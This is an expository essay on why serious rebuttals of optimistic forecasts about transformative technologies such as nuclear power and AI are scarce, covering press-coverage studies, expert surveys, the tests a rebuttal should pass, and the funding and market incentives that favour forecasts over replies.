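# Optimistic forecasts of transformative technology: why serious rebuttals are scarce and what one must contain

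## What optimistic forecasts claim and what a serious rebuttal is

An optimistic forecast is a claim that a technology will arrive, work and leave people far better off, usually with a rough date. The boldest forecasts are about transformative technology, meaning technology that people expect to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People expected this of nuclear power in the 1950s and expect it of artificial intelligence (AI) now. Those who make such forecasts are often techno-optimists, meaning they believe more generally that technology plays a key part in making good outcomes prevail over bad ones. However, a techno-optimist can still doubt a particular technology. Hype is a combination of grand promises and rising public attention, and a forecast that attracts it can still be true.

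### Examples from atomic power to AI

In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that a household supply of uranium-235 would soon give families heat, light and power. He said a reactor the size of a typewriter would drive the family car, though most families would prefer to travel in their nuclear rocket. As John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recount in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Langer also expected class, cities and nations to disappear. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out any of the devices, but he called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail".

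In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known promise of the period when he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter", along with an end to famine and much longer lives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, disputes the later claim by defenders of the nuclear industry that Strauss meant fusion, then a secret programme, rather than fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers today's plants. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest fusion, and when radio reporters asked about fission reactors a few days after the speech, Strauss said the day of such cheap power might be "close at hand". In 1974 nuclear experts still expected some 4,000 American plants by the end of the century, but Brown and Duguid counted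 about 100.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have merged with it and multiplied their intelligence millions of times over. He calls this event the Singularity, a metaphor from physics for a change too great for present minds to grasp. His main argument is the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote as it did in 2005. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the book, he also predicts that medicine will solve ageing within five to ten years and that renewable sources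 will cover all energy needs by the early 2030s. People disagree about how accurate the dates in his earlier predictions have been.

In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen revived Strauss's phrase in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that if intelligence and energy both become "too cheap to meter", all physical goods will end up as cheap as pencils. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and thinks the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion. He also argues that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. On who gains, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, but that figure does not measure how the other 98 percent is divided among everyone else. Andreessen gives almost no dates for his predictions and denies being a utopian, so his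 manifesto is harder to test than Kurzweil's book. Other optimistic forecasts of this kind include Eric Drexler's writings on molecular nanotechnology and "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

### Five claims in one

Forecasts like these bundle together five claims, which a reader can accept or reject one at a time.

1. The technology is possible. Langer needed a reactor the size of a typewriter, and Kurzweil needs robots as small as blood cells that can work inside the brain.
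2. It comes soon. Strauss hoped to live to see unmetered electricity.
3. It spreads widely, to most people and to most of what they need, at a price they can pay.
4. The harms are manageable, whether through better design, through law or through later inventions.
5. The result is good: people end up with better lives than they would have had without the technology.

Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. Fission is possible, and reactors have supplied power grids for decades, but the atomic forecast failed because the plants did not spread as the experts expected and their electricity never became nearly free. Kurzweil's 11,200-fold figure is good evidence that computing gets cheaper fast. The prediction that food, housing and medicine will become cheap needs a further premise, that AI will bring the same pace of progress to farms, building sites and hospitals.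 Kurzweil's premise is that progress in each field feeds progress in the rest.

The usual obstacle here is a bottleneck, a step that cannot go any faster and so limits the whole process. If doctors have to watch patients for five years to learn whether a drug is safe, a machine that invents the drug in an afternoon shortens only the time before the trial.

Forecasters differ most in how they handle harm. Kurzweil gives it a chapter. He writes that "our very survival is in question" if humanity fails to meet the challenges of the coming decades, then argues that there are promising ways to reduce the danger. Andreessen lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology and does not estimate how large the risk is.

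### How large the change is, and whether it is good

Public argument about AI mostly concerns its benefits and harms. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) address the prior question of whether AI will transform society at all. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. They call those who expect AGI to remake society "transformationalists" and those who doubt this "skeptics", and they divide each camp by how certain its members are.

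Strong transformationalists think radical change is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that one could be more certain of the outcome than of the technical process leading to it. Fisher and Severini place Kurzweil and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in this group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who represents the weak form, thinks the change depends on two conditions: present trends must continue, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks) must be feasible. He considers both conditions likely but not certain.

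Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions, but with different models. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that growth under competition always flattens into an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of one for endless growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when growth will flatten. Modis's forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent. Strong skeptics reject long-range prediction itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden thinks it is of little use, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

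Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists. A burden of proof determines which side must supply evidence and what follows if neither does. They think a transformationalist must show that machines can be intelligent, that the patterns of history will persist and that technology will keep growing exponentially, and that a strong transformationalist must be certain of all three. This asks too much of the weak form, which needs only a fair probability. Someone who fears the outcome needs even less. A one-in-twenty chance that a bridge will collapse is enough reason to close it, though not enough to predict that it will collapse. People also disagree about what should happen when neither side has evidence. The Precautionary Principle is roughly the rule that a new technology must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Andreessen counts it among his enemies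 because he thinks it would have stopped nearly all progress since fire.

Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI is self-reinforcing, because companies and states that think AGI is inevitable race to build it first, which makes it more likely. The sociology of expectations studies such effects, examining how promises about a technology's future shape present investment, policy and research.

These labels don't indicate whether a person welcomes the change. Bostrom and Suleyman are both transformationalists, and both wrote well-known books about the dangers of AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared Andreessen's manifesto with two other texts. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence with the wrong aims would wipe out humanity. The other is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which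 studies the harm AI does now to marginalised groups. They conclude that all three see AI as potentially transformative but disagree about what kind of future would follow. This is clearly true of MIRI and Andreessen, who both think very powerful AI is possible and will affect everyone, but disagree about the harm it will do. DAIR fits less well, since Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe its camp as rejecting grand futures altogether, and one text is a small sample of any camp's views. Still, the comparison shows that critics of present injustice don't simply hold a milder version of the views of those who fear extinction.

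People who fear superintelligence share several premises with those who welcome it, and an argument that AI will never achieve much counts against both views. A critic can't consistently claim both that AI does not work and that it will end the world, but can say that it probably won't work and would be very dangerous if it did.

Brown and Duguid object to an assumption that hopeful and fearful forecasters often share, that one can predict the future from the technology alone. Their best example is genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents expected these crops to spread, but protesters, regulators and shoppers stalled them in Europe and elsewhere. Farmers in the Americas later planted them widely, so society steered this technology more than it stopped it. Brown and Duguid also cited natural language processing as a technology that was always said to be about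 to arrive. Language models have since made it work, which is a reason not to treat a run of failed forecasts as proof that the next one will fail.

### Four kinds of criticism

Feasibility criticism is the objection that the technology will not work, or will not work as promised. Strauss's forecast of unmetered electricity drew this objection at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a power company, called the idea "a myth", arguing that fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Free uranium would not remove the cost of the plant and the wires.

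Critics who cite downside risk accept that the technology may work. Downside risk is the chance and size of harm if the technology arrives. The possible harms range from accidents and misuse to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. MIRI's warning is about existential catastrophe.

A third group of critics asks who owns the technology, who decides how to use it, and who is harmed so that others can gain. DAIR, for example, insists that communities may refuse a harmful system. Whether the goal is worth reaching is a separate question, because a forecast can come true in every detail and still describe a world that many people do not want. Some deaf people made this objection to cochlear implants, which hearing doctors had considered obviously good. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he writes that in an age of abundance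 the main struggle will be for purpose and meaning.

*Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design*, a protocol for public discussions of medical technology, has a table that lists similar points on the sceptics' side. They include whether the promise is plausible, what the side effects are, whether the poor will ever benefit without political intervention, and whether the supposed good is really a good. Another is whether some other means could produce the same good. This last point is an objection to spending the money, and it can be sound even when the forecast is correct.

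### Four tests for a rebuttal

A serious rebuttal presents the strongest version of the forecast, identifies the premise that fails, gives evidence, and could be overturned by new evidence. It can be wrong or impolite and still be serious. William Laurence of the *New York Times* had explained Strauss's promise by the low price of nuclear fuel. The man from Cleveland came close to a serious rebuttal when he replied that cheap fuel doesn't mean cheap electricity, which anyone with a utility's accounts could check. But he didn't address the strongest version of the forecast, in which the plants get cheaper too. The trade journal *Electrical World* called the same promise a "delusion" and complained that it would make electricity prices harder to explain to customers, but didn't rebut it.

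An invented case shows how the tests apply to a question of risk. A company promises to end hunger by 2045 with a kitchen machine in which engineered bacteria turn air, water and electricity into protein. It plans to put one in each of 100 million poor homes. It estimates the chance that a given machine leaks live bacteria at one in a million per year, and concludes that leaks are too rare to plan for. One critic answers that start-ups always talk like this. Another answers that people should not meddle with life. Neither says which premise is false, and it is hard to imagine a finding that would make either critic withdraw the objection.

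An ecologist takes more trouble. She grants that the machine works, arrives on time, reaches all 100 million homes and leaks no more often than the company says. Then she multiplies:

100,000,000 machines × 1/1,000,000 leaks per machine per year = 100 leaks per year

She attacks the premise that the harms are manageable. A leak matters only if the bacteria survive outdoors, so she puts the strain into 20 soils from the regions concerned and finds it alive a year later in 3 of them. If those soils are typical, about 15 leaks a year (100 × 3/20) leave a living colony. She also says she would change her mind if a strain died in every one of several hundred soils, or if the leak rate were one in a billion, which would mean one leak every ten years.

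She passes all four tests, but she has shown only that the company's reason for ignoring leaks no longer holds. To settle whether fifteen new colonies a year would do more damage than hunger does, she would need to estimate what a colony destroys and compare that with the lives the machine saves.

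## How lopsided the debate is: counts of coverage, research and opinion

People who call serious criticism scarce may mean that little of it exists, that few people come across it, or that little of it is thorough. Only thorough criticism can pass the four tests for a rebuttal. Researchers have often counted how much criticism newspapers print, at least about AI. Thoroughness is harder to measure, because someone has to read each piece and judge the argument.

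### Newspapers before ChatGPT

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of AI reporting by six mainstream British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60 percent of the 760 articles were prompted by an industry product or announcement, and reporters quoted people from industry more than any other group. They often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI without mentioning that experts disagreed about its effects. The 60 percent figure shows how often industry supplied the subject, but it doesn't show what the articles concluded, since a reporter can write a hostile article about a product launch.

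Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined the conclusions of 208 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students read the articles and found that benefits dominated in 46 percent and costs in 37 percent, with no clear lean in the rest. Much of that lead comes from the *Journal*, which published 100 of the articles and stressed benefits about twice as often as costs (58 percent to 27). Costs led in the *Post* (50 percent to 29) and the *Times* (43 to 38). If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 percent to 40.

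The lean depended far more on whom the reporter quoted. Vicsek and colleagues separated people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who were developing it, from everyone else:

| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
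| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A story about a new product naturally quotes its maker and would probably be friendly whoever it quoted, so these figures don't show that quoting an outsider would change the tone. Reporters also supplied criticism themselves in 11 of the 52 articles that quoted only invested people. Still, activists, the harshest critics, appeared in only 8 of the 208 articles, while people from companies appeared in 155.

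Few of the articles contained grand promises, and these were usually limited to a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Disappointment was more common. The *Times*, for instance, looked back on IBM's Watson, an AI system that had fallen far short of its early ambitions, as a lesson in hubris. More than half of the articles mentioned something that AI did badly, which suggests that press coverage was not simply enthusiastic.

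However, the complaints were mostly about the AI of the day, and almost none answered forecasts of what AI might become. Drawbacks dominated in 48 percent of the articles that dealt only with the present, and benefits dominated in 39 percent. Five articles dealt mainly with the future, and four of those stressed benefits. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to human existence.

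Coverage in European newspapers was similar. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) analysed 1,588 articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers, published from November 2020 to November 2022. They sorted the articles twice, once with trained human coders and once with software that groups words into topics and scores their tone. In both analyses, articles most often presented AI as a matter of everyday progress or its dangers (36 percent by hand, 30 percent by software) and least often as a question of ethics.

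The human coders found more favourable than unfavourable views of progress and of economic effects, while the software found the reverse. Zai and colleagues attribute the difference to the software, which could not identify who held which opinion. Measuring tone by software can therefore give the wrong direction for the imbalance, as well as the wrong size.

Earlier research found that reporters were also mostly positive about nanotechnology, and that this kind of optimism is most common for technologies that have not had a major accident. If that holds for AI, favorable coverage may show only that nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

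All three studies describe the period before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The last articles in the four-country sample appeared thirteen days before the release. Coverage surged in 2023, so the studies' percentages are a poor guide to what people read now.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared coverage of AI in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first ten months. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their study, reports that they found less cheerleading than critics of the press had alleged. Journalists at all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. But they tended to assume that AI's impact was unavoidable, even if its direction was still open. Magalhães thinks this served the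 big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who call for resistance. On this account, reporters contested the claim that the harms are manageable much more than the claim that the technology will arrive and spread.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the largest of the newer counts, covers 8,924 articles about AI from twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two language models to label the tone and moral of each article. They estimate that 33.1 percent of the North American articles were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. North American reporters also drew more lessons about risk, greed and bias, and fewer about progress and cooperation.

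North American news is negative in general, so that result does not necessarily mean American and Canadian journalists are unusually worried about AI. Piper and Pearman examined 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same search results and found that 40.8 percent of the North American ones were negative. Coverage of AI was less negative than coverage of those subjects. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally negative tone of North American news. The comparison articles all came from a search for "AI", so they are not a random sample of the news. Software again judged the tone, though these models handle context far better than word-sorting programs do.

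The tone of AI coverage varies greatly by subject and country. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) hand-coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles that Danish media published in 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They rated 47 percent positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative. The trade press was the most favourable, and companies that had decided against AI hardly ever made the news. One would expect stories about business successes to be positive, so the Danish result does not contradict the North American one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises an analysis that found almost no discussion of risk in China's state-aligned media.

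Criticism has grown sharply if it is measured by how often people mention risk at all. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI-related risks rose about twenty-five-fold, from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. The *Journal*'s coverage had been the most favorable of the three newspapers in 2021–22. Mentions of risk rose even faster in company reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, nearly matching the 45.2 percent that mentioned adopting AI that year.

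A mention is a very weak form of criticism, since a company can warn its investors about AI in one paragraph and promise them gains from it in the next. The counts also can't be combined into a single figure for "the media", because they differ in country, subject and what they treat as negative. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes large-scale research on how people talk about AI as a field that is still small. One study it reviews covers thirty years of the *New York Times* and found that both fear of losing control of AI and hope for benefits such as better healthcare were increasing. A newspaper can print more of both without either being a reply to the other.

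### Research papers

In 2002 Nick Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the dung fly than on existential risks. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* includes a chart showing that the Scopus database listed fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles or *Star Trek*. The comparison is crude, because biologists have good reasons to study beetles and a search for "human extinction" misses most work on nuclear winter, pandemics and asteroids.

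*The State of Global AI Safety Research* (2024), from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research between 2017 and 2022, even though the yearly number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled.

Most of the other 98 percent contains no forecast of any kind, so these figures don't show that optimists outnumber critics by 49 to 1. Someone who writes a paper on faster image recognition need not have a view on whether AI will end poverty. Much safety research also takes the optimistic forecast for granted. An engineer who stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, for example, usually expects the chatbot to be useful. The number of refutations could therefore be far smaller than the number of safety papers. The 2 percent is good evidence that researchers spend far more effort on making AI work than on making it safe,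 but weak evidence about how many of them have tried to refute a forecast.

### Experts and the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked similar questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56 percent of the experts, but only 17 percent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Among the public, 51 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. When Pew asked the public again in 2025, 50 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021.

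The experts know more about the technology, but they have also chosen to build careers on it, and people seldom choose a field they expect to do harm. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of that choice.

Optimistic experts are also more worried than the 56 percent figure implies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The two views are consistent, and a survey that asks only whether AI will be good or bad would count someone who holds both as an optimist.

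So the American public already believes that AI could go wrong. But a person who ticks "more concerned than excited" has not said which premise of the forecast is false, and neither had the critic of the kitchen machine who said that people should not meddle with life. Public worry gives politicians a reason to act, but people can't learn from it whether Amodei or Kurzweil has made a mistake.

### Why gloomy stories did well

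Marc Audétat, who studies science and society at the University of Lausanne, thinks pessimism about AI has been more successful than optimism. His *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (2022) starts from the fact that scientists, companies and journalists compete for people's limited attention. From the late 1990s, promoters of new technology offered cures for cancer and an end to ageing. He argues that by about 2010 these promises had become too optimistic to believe. Promoters then turned to "disruption", a darker story in which the technology overturns everyone's life, and found that it drew more notice and seemed more credible.

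Audétat's main example is the 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation. Within months journalists had turned it into a prediction that half of all jobs would disappear by 2034. Others went further, including a French physician who said in the media almost daily that AI would wreck the prospects of today's schoolchildren. By Audétat's account, a 2014 Pew report in which experts expected new jobs to balance the lost ones had almost no impact. The excitement faded only in the spring of 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke. That year, he writes, an OECD report put the share of American jobs at risk at only 9 percent.

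Audétat argues from examples rather than counts of articles, so he can't show that gloomy stories did better on average. American newspapers rarely mentioned mass unemployment in 2021–22, which fits his claim that the story had faded. His example also complicates the idea that attention favours optimists, because the forecast that spread widely was frightening, and it assumed that machines would soon do what their makers promised. The people who checked it task by task got a duller result, and for years few readers heard of them. A striking number may do more than a hopeful or fearful message to get a careful reply noticed.

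Warnings have become still more prominent since then. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critique of claims about human extinction, describes a "dramatic resurgence" of such warnings in 2025. Its examples are "AI 2027", a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The critique endorses the objection that these warnings distract regulators from the power AI companies already hold, which implies that the warnings are getting attention.

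Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who build it and already have an audience. In January 2026 Amodei followed his optimistic essay with 38 pages on the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he fears governments, companies and the public all vastly underestimate what could go wrong. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

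### The shortage of depth, on both sides

Criticism of AI is therefore plentiful and, outside China's state-aligned media, easy to find. Detailed criticism is scarce, especially replies that work through the premises of a particular forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a book-length argument, but it is a general case against building superintelligence and won't help a reader who wants to know whether AI could cure most diseases within ten years, and what that would put at risk. The evidence for this scarcity is weaker than the evidence on the volume of criticism, because it rests mainly on what well-read people have looked for and failed to find.

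Several of those people say that well-argued optimism is scarce too. Amodei said so in 2024 and admitted that he was partly responsible. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. The first is that market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he says, whereas the risks depend on what people do, so an hour spent on risk changes more. The second is that a company head who praises AI sounds like a propagandist. The third is that he dislikes the way some leaders talk about the future, like prophets leading their people to salvation. The fourth is that the few people who discuss radical futures do so in a "sci-fi" tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space travel, which leads others to take the subject less seriously.

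The argument from leverage is about where one person should put his effort, and it would hold even if the benefits were far larger than the risks. The amount that experts write about risk is therefore not a reliable measure of how bad they expect AI to be. The fear of sounding like a propagandist is reasonable, given how friendly American articles were when they quoted only people with something to sell. But those articles also show that there was always plenty of general optimism. Amodei thought a detailed picture of a good future was missing, and he suggested that biologists, economists and other specialists work together to write a better one than his. Kurzweil's books are detailed and hopeful, though Amodei would presumably call them science fiction.

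The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen came to a similar view, though he takes the danger very seriously. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he says he thinks most discussions of the danger are wrong to leave out the benefits. He expects most harms to be side effects of people's pursuit of good things, so understanding the harms requires a clear idea of what those people want. And if the worriers are wrong, slowing AI down could deprive humanity of a great deal.

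Nielsen also wrote a footnote that people later quoted in forum debates about AI risk. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and other books that argue for extraordinary dangers. He was surprised to find no work of similar depth arguing that superintelligence poses mostly "ordinary" risks, of the kind humanity already knows how to handle. People often called this obvious, he wrote, and then offered ridicule instead of an argument. He did recommend three short pieces, and conceded that "the sky is not falling" is an unpromising subject for a book.

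*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has since partly filled this gap. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, predicts that it will spread over decades, and argues that familiar kinds of safeguards can deal with most of its risks. The argument relies partly on doubt that superintelligence, as usually imagined, will come about. The view that the risks would be ordinary even with superintelligence still has no defence as thorough as Bostrom's attack on it.

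This gap is on the optimists' side, because the missing work would answer a frightening forecast. It suggests that thin argument is a general problem in this subject, and Nielsen thinks the subject itself is partly the cause. A strong warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, so the warning never comes true. Any route to catastrophe that a human can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The most convincing case for danger would describe a route in detail, which might help someone to follow it. The ecologist could publish her soil tests without making any machine more likely to leak, but a critic who had worked out how AI could help an amateur to build a new weapon would do better to keep quiet. Readers then couldn't tell whether the critic had an argument.

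## How money and careers favour the forecast over the reply

A forecast can raise money for the work it describes, while a rebuttal usually raises none. This is a more common reason for thin criticism than critics withholding a dangerous secret.

### How a promise attracts money

In 1993 Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher on technology and society, described the process as a cycle. Someone makes a broad promise that attracts interest and funds. Funders, users and regulators then turn the promise into requirements the technology must meet by certain dates. At each date they judge the results, and the promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise before the next round begins.

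Suppose a foundation gives the company with the kitchen machine $50 million and asks for a prototype that makes 50 grams of protein a day within three years. The engineers reach 20 grams. The company says a better strain of bacteria will close the gap and asks for another $30 million. The foundation's staff recommended the first grant, so they have a reason to recommend the second. When they discuss it, nobody asks whether the bacteria survive outdoors, because that was not a requirement.

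Van Lente's work helped found the sociology of expectations. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) calls expectations "generative", meaning that they help produce the activity they describe. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps that listed what each stage of production had to achieve, and by when, to keep up the pace. The makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools worked to those dates because they expected everyone else to do so. The prediction came true partly because so many companies planned around it.

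Belief alone was not enough, because physics also had to allow smaller components. Strauss's promise of cheap atomic power attracted public money and private orders too, but the plants stayed expensive, and from the 1970s American utilities cancelled orders for more than a hundred reactors. The cycle usually breaks when the people paying compare the results with the promise and stop paying. Good work can then lose its funding along with bad. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most British funding for it soon disappeared.

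These checks test some of the five claims in a forecast much better than others. A funder will notice if the machine doesn't work or arrives late. But milestones seldom cover harm to people outside the deal, so a project can meet them all and still be dangerous.

### Who would pay for a rebuttal

A correct rebuttal helps everyone who would have wasted money on the technology or suffered from it, but its author can't charge them. Economists call something like this a public good and expect people to produce too little of it.

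Let *V* be the value to society of a correct rebuttal that people act on, *s* the share of that value that the author captures, *p* the probability that the author is right and people listen, and *c* the cost of the work. An author who cares only about the reward will write the rebuttal if

*p* × *s* × *V* > *c*

Society gains on average when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. Rebuttals that meet this condition but not the other are worth writing, but nobody writes them.

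Suppose a government is about to spend $200 million on a system that can't work. An engineer could show this with six months of unpaid work, but she would lose $60,000 in income. She thinks she has a 10 percent chance of being right and stopping the project. Success would bring her about $20,000 in fees, or 0.01 percent of the money saved.

- Society's expected gain: 0.1 × $200,000,000 = $20,000,000
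- Her expected gain: 0.1 × 0.0001 × $200,000,000 = $2,000

Society would gain more than 300 times what the work costs, but she would lose $58,000 on average by doing it, so she does something else. To break even, she would need to receive 0.3 percent of the value, which is thirty times her actual share.

A founder who owns a tenth of a company becomes $20 million richer on paper if a persuasive forecast adds $200 million to its value. That gain depends on investors believing the forecast, which they may do for years before anyone can tell whether it was right.

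The formula leaves out rewards that don't depend on being right, such as a newspaper's fee or the pleasure of an argument. These help to explain why criticism of AI is plentiful but seldom detailed. An opinion piece might take two days, cost its author $1,000 in lost income and bring in $1,500 in money and attention. Even if the engineer's report brought her twice that much attention, it would offset little of her $60,000 cost, so she would have to be willing to write it at a loss. Many people are, including professors with secure salaries and anyone who believes that lives depend on the answer, so the argument implies that rebuttals will be scarce but not absent.

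It also predicts a shortage of careful optimism from people with nothing to sell. An economist who spends a year working out whether AI could end poverty gains as little from the work as the engineer does.

Criticism does better when its author can sell it. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced a chart called the hype cycle to warn companies not to buy a new technology just because everyone was talking about it. Gartner's clients pay for such judgements because waiting can save them money. But they pay to learn whether a product will work for them, and have much less reason to pay for a study of what it might do to other people. A prize or grant can increase what a critic earns from that kind of study.

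### Why prices reflect the optimists

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller found a similar imbalance in financial markets. He argued that when investors disagree about an asset and can't easily bet against it, its price reflects the views of the most optimistic among them.

Suppose ten investors each want at most one share in a company. The first thinks a share is worth $10, the second $20, and so on up to $100, so the average valuation is $55. Only three shares are for sale. The investors who value them at $100, $90 and $80 buy them, and the highest price at which all three sell is $80. The other seven think that is too much, but they can only decline to buy. Their doubts have no effect on the price, which would still be $80 if all seven thought the company was worthless.

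Doubters usually bet against a share by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back later for less. If each investor could do this with one share, the price would fall to $40. The three who value the company at $10, $20 and $30 would each sell a borrowed share, bringing the total to six, and the six who value it at $50 or more would buy them. The price ends up below the average valuation because there are now twice as many shares to sell. A company that sells new shares at $80 instead of $40 raises twice as much money per share and can spend it on the promised technology and on publicity for it.

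Miller's result depends on investors sticking to their own estimates. The buyer at $80 might reason that the doubters know something, and offer less. In 1987 Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia showed that if investors account for the views that short sellers can't express, prices need not be too high on average, although bad news takes longer to affect them.

The argument fits some AI companies better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and outsiders have almost no way to bet against a private company. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, has traded publicly for decades, and anyone with a suitable account can short it. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts Nvidia's market value at $1.2 trillion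 at the end of 2023 and about $6 trillion in October 2026. Someone who shorted $1,000 of its shares at the first date and held on until the second would have lost about $4,000. Prices that high might be a sign that pessimists are missing from the market, but the optimists had also been right about demand for Nvidia's chips.

Short selling pays for some thorough criticism. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research, a firm that bet against companies and then published its reasons, reported that the truck maker Nikola had filmed one of its vehicles rolling down a hill to make it look as if it was driving under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder of fraud in 2022, though President Trump later pardoned him. Hindenburg stood to make enough from a fall in Nikola's share price to pay for months of investigation.

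Betting against a company's shares can't pay for most work on downside risk, because harm to outsiders lowers the share price only if the company has to pay for it. If the owner of the kitchen machine isn't legally liable for colonies of bacteria, a short seller has no use for the ecologist's soil tests. A bet on human extinction can't pay for the work either, because nobody would be left to collect.

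### Careers and access

Many of the people best able to judge optimistic AI forecasts work, or hope to work, for companies that benefit from those forecasts. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Those who stay in universities often depend on the same companies for funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Neither study shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions. A professor who accepts a grant from Google may already have been friendly to Google, and some critics of the industry have taken its money.

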